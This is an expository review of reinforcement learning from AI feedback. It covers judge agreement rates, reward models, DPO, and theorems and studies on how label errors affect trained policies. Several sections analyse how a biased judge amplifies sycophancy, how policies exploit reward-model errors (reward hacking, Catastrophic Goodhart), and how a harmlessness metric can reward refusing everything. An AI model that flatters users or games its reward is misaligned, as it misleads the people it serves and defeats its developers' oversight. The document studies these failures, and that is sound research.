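# Label agreement and policy quality in training on AI feedback

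## From preference labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot write down as a rule or check with a program, such as tact or clarity. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the judgements instead, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. The model that compares or scores replies is called the judge, and the model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible replies.

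Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it picks the same reply as a human rater. Their goal is a good policy, but they take this count before they train the policy.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced RLAIF at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model compared replies against written principles. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert calls RLAIF a default method. One reason is price. Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more, and the cost of one from a leading model at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse, since an AI judge tends to repeat the same error where people's errors vary.

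Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria, or written checklists for grading replies, in the training or data pipelines of four Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), but adds that the developers often only partly document the practice.

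### How a label changes the policy

Training starts from the supervised baseline, a model that has already learned to imitate example replies. Developers give it a prompt, sample two replies and ask a labeler which is better. Comparisons are easier to collect than written examples because most people can recognise the better of two replies more readily than they can write an ideal one.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One reply reads "Jacob Zuma". The human rater preferred the other reply, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source.

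Thousands of such choices go into a reward model, which gives any reply to any prompt a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability of choosing A approaches one as A's reward rises further above B's, and it is 50% when the rewards are equal. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The adjustment is large for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and almost zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

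The policy then trains against these scores. It writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can drift towards replies that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy π₀:

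maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The distance between the two policies is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. Here β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β means a smaller penalty for the same divergence. Many papers, and Lambert's book, instead use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of β as used here.

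This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Because the penalty is itself an average over the policy's replies, it can share one average with the reward. The sum then turns into a distance between π and a reweighted copy of π₀, and that distance reaches its minimum when the two are equal:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Real training runs approximate this solution and may stop well short of it, but it shows how β turns a modest gap in reward into a large gap in behaviour.

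Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to skip the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards for two replies to the same prompt are subtracted. Developers can then put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train directly on the labeled pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The policy now acts as an implicit reward model, and a wrong label still pushes it toward the worse reply.

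A judge can also supply the reward during training. The usual reward model learns from replies that an early policy wrote, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how it becomes "stale" as the policy starts to produce different replies. In the paper's alternative, the judge grades each new reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This method needs no preference dataset or separate reward model.

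Recent systems extend this with rubrics. In one of Lambert's examples, a user requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and then lists softer criteria such as precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes dropping conventional scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that no program can check, the model in training grades replies against rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. The developers report needing only a small set of human annotations. Because the judge changes during training, an agreement rate measured at the start does not describe the judge at the end.

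### Two measurements

Lee and colleagues define both of the quantities at issue. The agreement rate, which they call AI labeler alignment, is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the human label:

agreement rate = (pairs on which judge and human choose the same reply) / (all pairs)

A judge often returns a probability for each reply. For this purpose, the more probable reply counts as the judge's choice, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1 and 0. The pairs are fixed in advance and usually come from an early policy or other models. The same formula works for a reward model, with the higher-scoring reply as the choice.

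A win rate compares a finished policy with another policy. Evaluators see both policies' replies to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer the first policy's reply. At 50%, neither policy is better. In Lee and colleagues' study, human evaluators ranked the replies without ties, on prompts held out from training. In conversations about harmful topics, many replies were equally safe, so ranking them made little sense. For these conversations, the researchers instead used a harmless rate, which is the share of replies that evaluators consider harmless when they rate each one alone.

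Label agreement and policy quality are measured on different text. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so after a successful run its replies differ from the ones used to measure agreement.

### What human disagreement does to the figure

When an AI judge agrees with human raters on 78% of pairs, some of the other 22% are the raters' errors rather than the judge's, since human raters also disagree with one another.

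Rater errors lower a judge's measured agreement. Suppose every pair has a better reply, and each rater independently finds it 85% of the time. Two raters would then agree on about 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always found the better reply would match one rater's labels on only 85% of pairs, and a judge that found it 90% of the time would match on 78% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15).

These numbers are similar to real ones. Lee and colleagues report 78% agreement for their best judge on summaries, and estimate that human raters agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on the source dataset. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, since they measured it only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge matched 72.4% of decisive human choices, a higher rate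 than two annotators matched each other. When ties counted as a third possible answer, agreement fell to 51–53%. A judge that exceeds human-to-human agreement need not be better than people at the task. In the calculation above, a judge as good as a single rater would equal human-to-human agreement, and a slightly better one would exceed it.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers validate benchmarks for long answers, found that agreement among experts, and between judges and experts, was substantially higher when comparing three systems clearly separated in quality than when comparing systems close in quality. A developer can therefore raise a judge's agreement rate without changing the judge, by testing it on easier pairs. Two replies sampled from one policy will often be close in quality, and so harder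 to judge.

The calculation so far assumes that human disagreement is error around a right answer. That assumption often fails, since one rater may want a short reply and another a thorough one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between lapses of attention, real differences in how raters read the task, and the effect of forcing a rater to pick one answer when two seem reasonable. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that scored best on the standard agreement check performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable rating.

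Averaging over more raters does not solve this, because groups of raters can differ systematically. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of three experts and of five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Correlation is a different statistic from an agreement rate, but the same problem applies to both. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the rest of the group. The judge was the largest of six that Narayanan tested from one model family, with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers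 stayed at about 0.05 or below. Both sets of ratings passed the usual reliability checks, so a correction for rater noise would not have revealed the problem. These results come from one dataset, and the two groups also worked under different procedures, so the cause of the difference is unknown. They still show that a claim of "agreement with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

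### One comparison, in numbers

The South African question can illustrate the whole pipeline, using the steps from Lee and colleagues and invented probabilities. The judge evaluates the pair of replies once in each order, because the order can affect the result. It gives the Ramaphosa reply a probability of 0.8 when that reply comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, which favors the Ramaphosa reply. The human rater chose the same reply, so the pair counts as a full agreement.

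The reward model, however, is trained on the judge's probability of 0.6. If it fits this pair exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Suppose the starting policy produces the two replies equally often. After training at β = 1, the policy produces the Ramaphosa reply in 60% of the cases where it produces either one. At β = 5, the odds of that reply are 1.5⁵ to 1, and its share is 88%. Other values of the judge's probability give the following results.

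| Judge's probability for the reply the human chose | Counts as agreement | Reward gap | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 2.94 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.51 | yes | 0.04 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.49 | no | −0.04 | 49% | 45% |
| 0.05 | no | −2.94 | 5% | under 0.1% |

If a judge's probability for the better reply falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the pair changes from agreement to disagreement, but at β = 5 the policy's probability of producing that reply falls by only ten percentage points. If the judge's probability falls further, to 0.05, the agreement rate doesn't change, but the policy almost never produces the better reply. Many pipelines round the labels before fitting the reward model. Rounding removes the difference between a confident label and a near tie, so the size of the reward gap between the two replies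 depends on what the other pairs in the data imply.

Those other pairs matter in any case, because a reward model learns from features that recur across thousands of pairs rather than storing one gap for each. The Ramaphosa reply is correct and also contains a caution to check the latest sources. If the judge favours such cautions in general, the reward model will score replies higher for including them on every prompt, even where they are useless, and even though the label on this pair counted as a success.

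Two judges with the same agreement rate can produce quite different rewards for training, and a judge can gain several points of agreement on pairs that hardly affect what the policy learns. Developers still choose judges by agreement rate, and people also cite it as evidence in a dispute over whether anyone has specified human values. Both uses require knowing when a higher agreement rate means a better policy.

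## The theory of random and systematic label errors under optimisation

An agreement rate counts all of a judge's errors equally, but their effect on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Errors spread evenly over all kinds of reply largely cancel out in the fitted reward model. When errors favour one kind of reply, they raise its reward, and the policy then produces more of it. Theorems published between 2024 and 2026 quantify these effects, though all of them simplify real training.

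### How reweighting magnifies errors

In the exact solution given earlier, π*, each reply's starting probability is weighted by e^(β r(x, y)), and Z(x) is the average of that weight under the starting policy. An identity in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the cost of falling short of this solution. For any policy π:

E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

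Only the last term depends on π, so the loss from stopping training short of π* is the remaining divergence from π* divided by β.

Z(x) cancels in the odds between two replies to the same prompt. Training multiplies those odds by e^(β × reward gap), so an error in the reward gap is scaled by β and then exponentiated. A reply that the starting policy never produces stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

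### From biased labels to changed behaviour

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is wrong. Their main theorem holds for any behaviour that one can score, such as length or hedging. Let g(x, y) be the score, for instance 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

E_π*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

The proof starts from the average of g under the trained policy, which equals the average of g · e^(βr) under the starting policy divided by Z(x), the starting policy's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the starting policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and e^(βr) in the numerator. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average weight, e^(βr), than replies overall, whether that weight comes from the behaviour or from something that tends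 to accompany it.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of starting replies that show the behaviour, m₁ the average weight among those replies, and m₀ the average weight among the rest:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of replies with the behaviour minus the average reward of replies without it. The sign of this gap therefore determines the direction of change under weak optimisation. The theorem guarantees that this holds for some range of small β, but doesn't give the width of that range.

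Only some of the labels contribute to the reward gap. A comparison between two flattering replies doesn't show whether the labeler prefers flattery to correction, so Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that the labeler prefers the reply with the behaviour. Their bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs from the starting policy. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the labeler's probabilities exactly, each log-odds equals the difference in fitted reward between the two replies, so the bias statistic equals the mean reward gap.

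Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. For preferences that break this rule, the paper proves the weaker result that the mean gap is at least the bias statistic minus an allowance for the model's fitting error. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by three percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.33. A bias statistic below that does not show whether the mean gap is positive. In an example from the paper with four replies, the statistic is +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

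These results also assume unlimited comparisons, a reward function that can take any value on any reply, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model learns from a finite sample and reuses features across prompts, and a real policy shares parameters across prompts, so a change on one prompt affects the others. Shapira and colleagues accept that these differences could alter the predicted effect, but in their tests of public reward models the sign of the gap did predict the direction of change.

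### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose that 20% of comparisons pair a flattering reply with a correcting one, and that the reference labeler always prefers the correction. Judge S errs only on these pairs, choosing the flattering reply 73.1% of the time. Judge R errs at random on 14.6% of all pairs. Since 0.2 × 0.731 ≈ 0.146, both judges agree with the reference on 85.4% of comparisons.

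For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all flattering replies share one reward, all correcting replies share another, and the other 80% of comparisons come from other prompts. The reward gap δ is then the log-odds that the judge prefers flattery, which is log(0.731/0.269), or 1.00, for judge S and log(0.146/0.854), or −1.76, for judge R. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βδ).

If the starting policy flatters on 10% of these prompts, its odds of flattering are 1 to 9. With judge S at β = 1, the odds become 2.72 to 9, so it flatters on 23% of them. The covariance formula gives the same result, an increase of 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.17 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The table also includes a judge that errs at random far more often than R, and judge S tested on data in which flattery rarely comes up.

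| Judge | Agreement rate | δ | Flattery at β = 1 | Flattery at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: favours flattery | 85.4% | +1.00 | 23% | 69% |
| R: random errors on 14.6% of pairs | 85.4% | −1.76 | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| Random errors on 40% of pairs | 60% | −0.41 | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| S, with flattery at issue in 2% of pairs | 98.5% | +1.00 | 23% | 69% |

A judge with random errors that agrees with the reference only 60% of the time reduces flattery, while a biased judge that agrees 98.5% of the time raises it almost sevenfold at β = 3. Random errors shrink the reward gap towards zero but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of all pairs. A bias can reverse the gap by affecting more than half of the pairs it concerns, however small a share of the test set those pairs are.

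The comparison is unfair to judge S in one respect. It makes no mistakes on the other 80% of pairs, so a policy trained on its labels would learn those prompts better. Judge R's errors on those pairs shrink the reward gap but leave the better reply with the higher reward, so stronger optimisation can compensate for them, whereas it worsens the effect of judge S's errors on the remaining 20%.

Best-of-N selection gives a worse result, because it uses only the order of the rewards. With judge S, the selected reply is flattering whenever at least one of the N candidates is. That happens 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with sixteen. Given enough labels to reveal the order, a judge that preferred the flattering reply in only 51% of mixed pairs would lead to the same percentages. With judge R, the selected reply is flattering only if every candidate is.

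Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents flattery from increasing. For judge S, the correction subtracts δ, here 1.00, from the reward of every flattering reply, which holds flattery at 10%. Developers can apply it only if they already know about the bias and can reliably detect flattery during training.

### Two limits on amplification

The factor p(1 − p) in the formula for the change in share is close to zero when the starting policy almost never or almost always flatters. With judge S at β = 3, a policy that starts out flattering on 0.1% of prompts ends up at 2%, while one that starts at 10% ends up at 69%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune to amplification.

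The first policy's resistance to the biased judge depends on β, however. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor of 20 in both cases, but the first policy starts from lower odds. At β = 7 it flatters on 52% of these prompts. A rare behaviour stays rare under a biased judge while optimisation is weak, but the strength needed to make it common grows only with the logarithm of how rare it is.

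The other limit arises because the bias statistic averages log-odds rather than counting wins. Suppose 90% of flattering replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are extreme and win only 1% of the time. Flattery then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, so the judge would look biased towards flattery by a simple count. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the mild replies and −4.60 for the extreme ones, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. The reward therefore penalises flattery on average, and weak optimisation reduces it.

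This protection also fails under stronger optimisation. As β grows, the exponential weights push the extreme replies out of the policy, and the mild ones, which get a higher reward than corrections, come to dominate. In this example, flattery exceeds its starting share of 10% once β passes about 0.1, and it reaches 13% at β = 1 and 25% at β = 3.

The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all flattering replies get a reward of 1, and corrections get 0 apart from a few that get much more. If 1% of corrections receive a reward of 3, flattery rises from 10% to 20% at β = 1, then falls to 2.6% at β = 3 as the few high-reward corrections come to dominate. The mean gap, and any measure computed from typical pairs, is therefore a better predictor of the first step of training than of the last.

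### Why more labels remove random error and not bias

Suppose developers ask each judge for five independent labels per pair and keep the majority. Judge R's error rate falls from 14.6% to 2.5%, but judge S chooses flattery on mixed pairs 88% of the time instead of 73%. Judge S's agreement with the reference therefore drops to 82.5%, and the policy trained on its labels flatters on 44% of prompts at β = 1 instead of 23%. Averaging the five labels would avoid this increase, but would only give a more precise estimate of the 73.1%. If judge S always gives the same answer for a given pair, repeated labels change nothing. Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels are low in noise and high in bias suggests that repeated labels help less with AI judges than with people.

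When errors really are random, training tolerates a surprising number of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the best achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log n, D)

where n is the number of comparisons and D is the allowed divergence from the starting policy. Noisy labels leave this rate unchanged and lower only the constant in front of it. The two quantities need to grow together, since divergence beyond about log n gives the policy room to exploit a reward model that the data can't support. The returns are slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log n) by only 40%.

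They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and smaller reward models trained on its preferences. In the noisy condition, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold judge's ranking, an agreement rate of about 66%. The best achievable gain still followed the square-root-logarithmic curve, which explained 95–96% of the variation, compared with 97–99% with clean labels. The noise was mild because it followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which most flipped labels fall on pairs of nearly equal quality. They selected or reweighted sampled replies rather than training a policy, and they did not include systematic bias. In a similar result for reward models, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that randomly swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points.

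Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put both kinds of error into one bound. In each of K rounds, a learner compares its policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy and receives one label from each of M sources. An ideal labeler prefers the learner's output with some probability, and each source has its own probability, which may differ. The total of these differences over all K rounds is at most ω for every source. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best possible policy, as the ideal labeler would judge it. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm achieves:

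regret ≤ √(K/M) + ω

The first term comes from the scatter of individual labels around their probabilities, and more sources reduce it. The second comes from the shift in the probabilities themselves and doesn't depend on M. Shi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 rounds and sources whose probabilities are off by one percentage point on average, ω is 100. The sum √(K/M) + ω is then 100 + 100 = 200 for one source and 10 + 100 = 110 for a hundred. Adding sources helps little once √(K/M) is below ω, which happens here from the second source onwards.

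Even this result depends on an algorithm that gives less weight to the comparisons where its estimates are most uncertain. The paper constructs a case in which a standard method that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased has regret that reaches ω√K. When ω is only 10, that regret is 1,000, compared with about 110 for the weighted method using one source.

The bound is the same for judge S and judge R. If the reference always prefers one reply, judge S's probabilities are off by 0.731 on a fifth of the comparisons, and judge R's are off by 0.146 on all of them. The average error is the same, and so is ω. The theorem covers the worst case for a given total error, so it doesn't reflect the fact that judge R's errors leave the order of every pair intact. For both judges, ω grows in proportion to K, and with errors of that size no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will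 shrink over time.

The setting also differs from ordinary preference training in that the learner collects new labels in every round and the sources' labels are independent once the pair is fixed. Judges built on the same language model may share random errors as well as bias, in which case M overstates the number of independent sources. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human raters who work under the same conditions will also tend to err in the same direction, and that a reward model will probably learn this bias.

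### Errors on replies that the policy rarely writes

Even with unbiased labels, a reward model fitted to limited data scores some replies too high and others too low, and training pushes the policy towards those scored too high. Whether this does harm depends on how the errors relate to quality.

The reward is the sum V + X, where V is a reply's true quality and X is the error. The weight on a reply is e^(βV) · e^(βX). If X is independent of V among the starting policy's replies, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, and this average cancels against the same factor in Z(x). The trained policy therefore reaches exactly the quality that training on V alone would have given, but the error makes it move further from its starting point to do so.

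The cancellation requires the average of e^(βX) to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why this condition matters. When errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper bound. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces a reply that mistakenly receives an enormous reward.

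Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores were broadly consistent with light tails. A judge that grades replies from 1 to 10 can't produce a heavy tail, because its scores have a ceiling. But Kwa and colleagues write that the other condition, independence between error and quality, seems not to hold in practice.

A bounded reward can also fail badly when its errors fall on the bad replies. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that writes bad replies with a small probability ε and good ones otherwise, where the judge overrates the bad ones. Suppose ε is 0.1%, good replies are worth 0, bad ones are worth −1, and the judge scores the bad ones at +1. The judge's average squared error on the policy's replies is 0.004, and it would rank only 0.2% of pairs drawn from this policy in the wrong order.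 After training at β = 7, bad replies make up 52% of the output, and at β = 10 they make up 96%.

Their general bound shows where the danger comes from. It compares the policy trained on a reward r with the policy that training on the true reward h would give:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × Var(h − r)

Regret here is the shortfall in the penalised objective. The variance measures the reward's error on the replies people have labeled. Coverage is the largest factor by which training on r, or on any blend of r and h, can raise a reply's probability above its frequency among the labeled replies. In the example, the variance stays at 0.004 while coverage grows from 1 at β = 0 to about 520 at β = 7. A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the labeled replies include those that training will make common.

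An agreement rate measured on the starting policy's replies has the same weakness, and fixing it with a larger test set takes many labels. When the bad replies take many different forms and each label corrects only its own reply, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead propose labeling replies that could become common under some plausible reward close to the judge's. In the same model, the number of labels this needs doesn't depend on ε.

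The theory assumes that training reaches the exact reweighted policy and that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which one typically can't verify, according to the paper. The assumption that a label corrects only one reply is pessimistic, since a real reward model would also apply the correction to similar replies.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can rank every pair correctly and still work poorly in training, and the covariance formula suggests why. When g is the reward, its average initially rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance over the policy's replies. When g is true quality, the initial rate is the covariance of quality and reward, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. An agreement rate depends only on how a judge orders replies, so it doesn't measure how far apart the judge's scores are.

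*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on training time for policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. The time needed to raise average reward, or true quality, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by a thousand therefore multiplies the bound by ten. When the variance is small, the replies the policy tends to write all score about the same, so the gradient is close to zero. The harder part of the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

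They show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, for example one that ranks all replies correctly but gives almost the same score to every reply the policy is likely to write. Another reward model ranks nearly every pair wrongly yet improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good reply much higher than all the others. They also show that the best reward model depends on the policy, since scores that clearly separate one model's typical replies may hardly differ across another's.

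The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from sampled replies. The two consequences also assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible reply, so learning about one reply does not directly affect similar ones.

Razin and colleagues checked the predictions on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a strong reward model as the gold judge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built an artificial reward model that kept the gold judge's ranking but moved its scores closer together. Before measuring variance, they put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the artificial one and the gold judge.

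| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold judge. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score after one pass. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's own replies and −0.51 on UltraFeedback replies. The negative signs are partly due to the artificial model, and Razin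 and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Reward variance affects training speed, and accuracy matters more the longer training runs. The gold score levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with the gold judge, and could then fall. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting policy. That rise didn't carry over to the gold score because the model was inaccurate. Which reward model gave the best gold score depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one.

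## Policies trained on AI and on human labels, compared by human raters

The most direct test of AI labels is to train one policy on them and another on human labels, then ask people which policy writes better replies. Lee and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2024. Its models are several generations old, but a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites it as evidence that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost.

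### One pipeline, two sets of labels

The study used PaLM 2, a family of Google models. The large version supplied the AI labels, and every policy and reward model started from the extra-small version. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless replies in conversations about dangerous topics. Lee and colleagues took human-labelled pairs of responses from existing datasets, about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then trained a policy against each.

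Lee and colleagues chose the labeler's prompt by its agreement rate on 3,000–4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, the best prompt defined a good summary and asked the labeler to explain its reasoning before choosing, which gave 78.0% agreement. Without the request for reasoning, agreement was 77.4%, and adding eight worked examples to that prompt lowered it to 69.8%. Averaging over sixteen randomly sampled explanations lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger drops when the sampling was more random. They suspect that the sampled explanations were of lower quality, so averaging over more of them added errors instead of canceling them out.

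Human evaluators then compared the finished policies on new prompts, with three raters for each set of replies. In the table, reward model accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with held-out human labels. The last two columns give the win rate against the supervised baseline for the first two tasks and the harmless rate for the third.

| Task | Agreement of AI labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Policy result, AI labels | Policy result, human labels |
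|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

The policies trained on AI labels and on human labels did about equally well on summaries and helpfulness. In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels for 50% of summaries and 52% of helpful replies, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did significantly better, and both policies scored above the baseline's 64%.

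Human evaluators judged replies from the policy trained on AI labels harmless more often than replies from the policy trained on human labels, even though the AI labels differed from the human ones on more than a quarter of pairs and produced a slightly less accurate reward model. This is hard to explain if every disagreement was an error by the AI labeler. Some may have been mistakes in the human labels. The AI labeler also judged every pair by which reply was more harmful, whereas the original raters may have differed in what they counted as harm. The study doesn't test either explanation. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%.

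The two pipelines differed in more than the source of their labels. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were all-or-nothing choices. For summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, each chosen because it made that model more accurate. To pick the final version of each policy, Lee and colleagues took four high-reward candidates, had a language model compare their replies with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore had some influence even on the policy trained on human labels, which could have made the two policies more alike. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after a correction for length, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline.

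### Large and small labelers

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the extra-small model as labeler, so that the labeler was no larger than the policy. The labeler's agreement rate was 62.7%, compared with 73.8% for a mid-sized model and 78.0% for the large one. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeler. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

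The small labeler's most common fault was position bias, which helps explain why its labels were still useful. On 56% of pairs, it chose the same position in both orders, almost always the second. The large model did so on 18% of pairs. Each label averages the probabilities from the two orders, so much of this bias cancelled out. For example, if the summary that people prefer gets a probability of 0.10 when it comes first and 0.86 when it comes second, the average is 0.48. That counts as a full disagreement but gives the worse summary a reward advantage of only 0.08.

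The reward model trained on these labels matched 66.4% of held-out human preferences, so it was apparently more accurate than the labels themselves. That would happen if many of the labels' errors were unrelated to the content of the summaries and partly cancelled out in training. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, but Lee and colleagues measured the labels' agreement rate on the easier set, which included only pairs where the human rater was confident.

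### Grading replies during training

The small labeler did better when it graded the policy's replies during training, a method Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. On summaries, the resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, significantly more than the 68% for the policy trained on the same labeler's pairwise labels. When evaluators compared the two policies with each other, they preferred the one trained with direct RLAIF 60% of the time.

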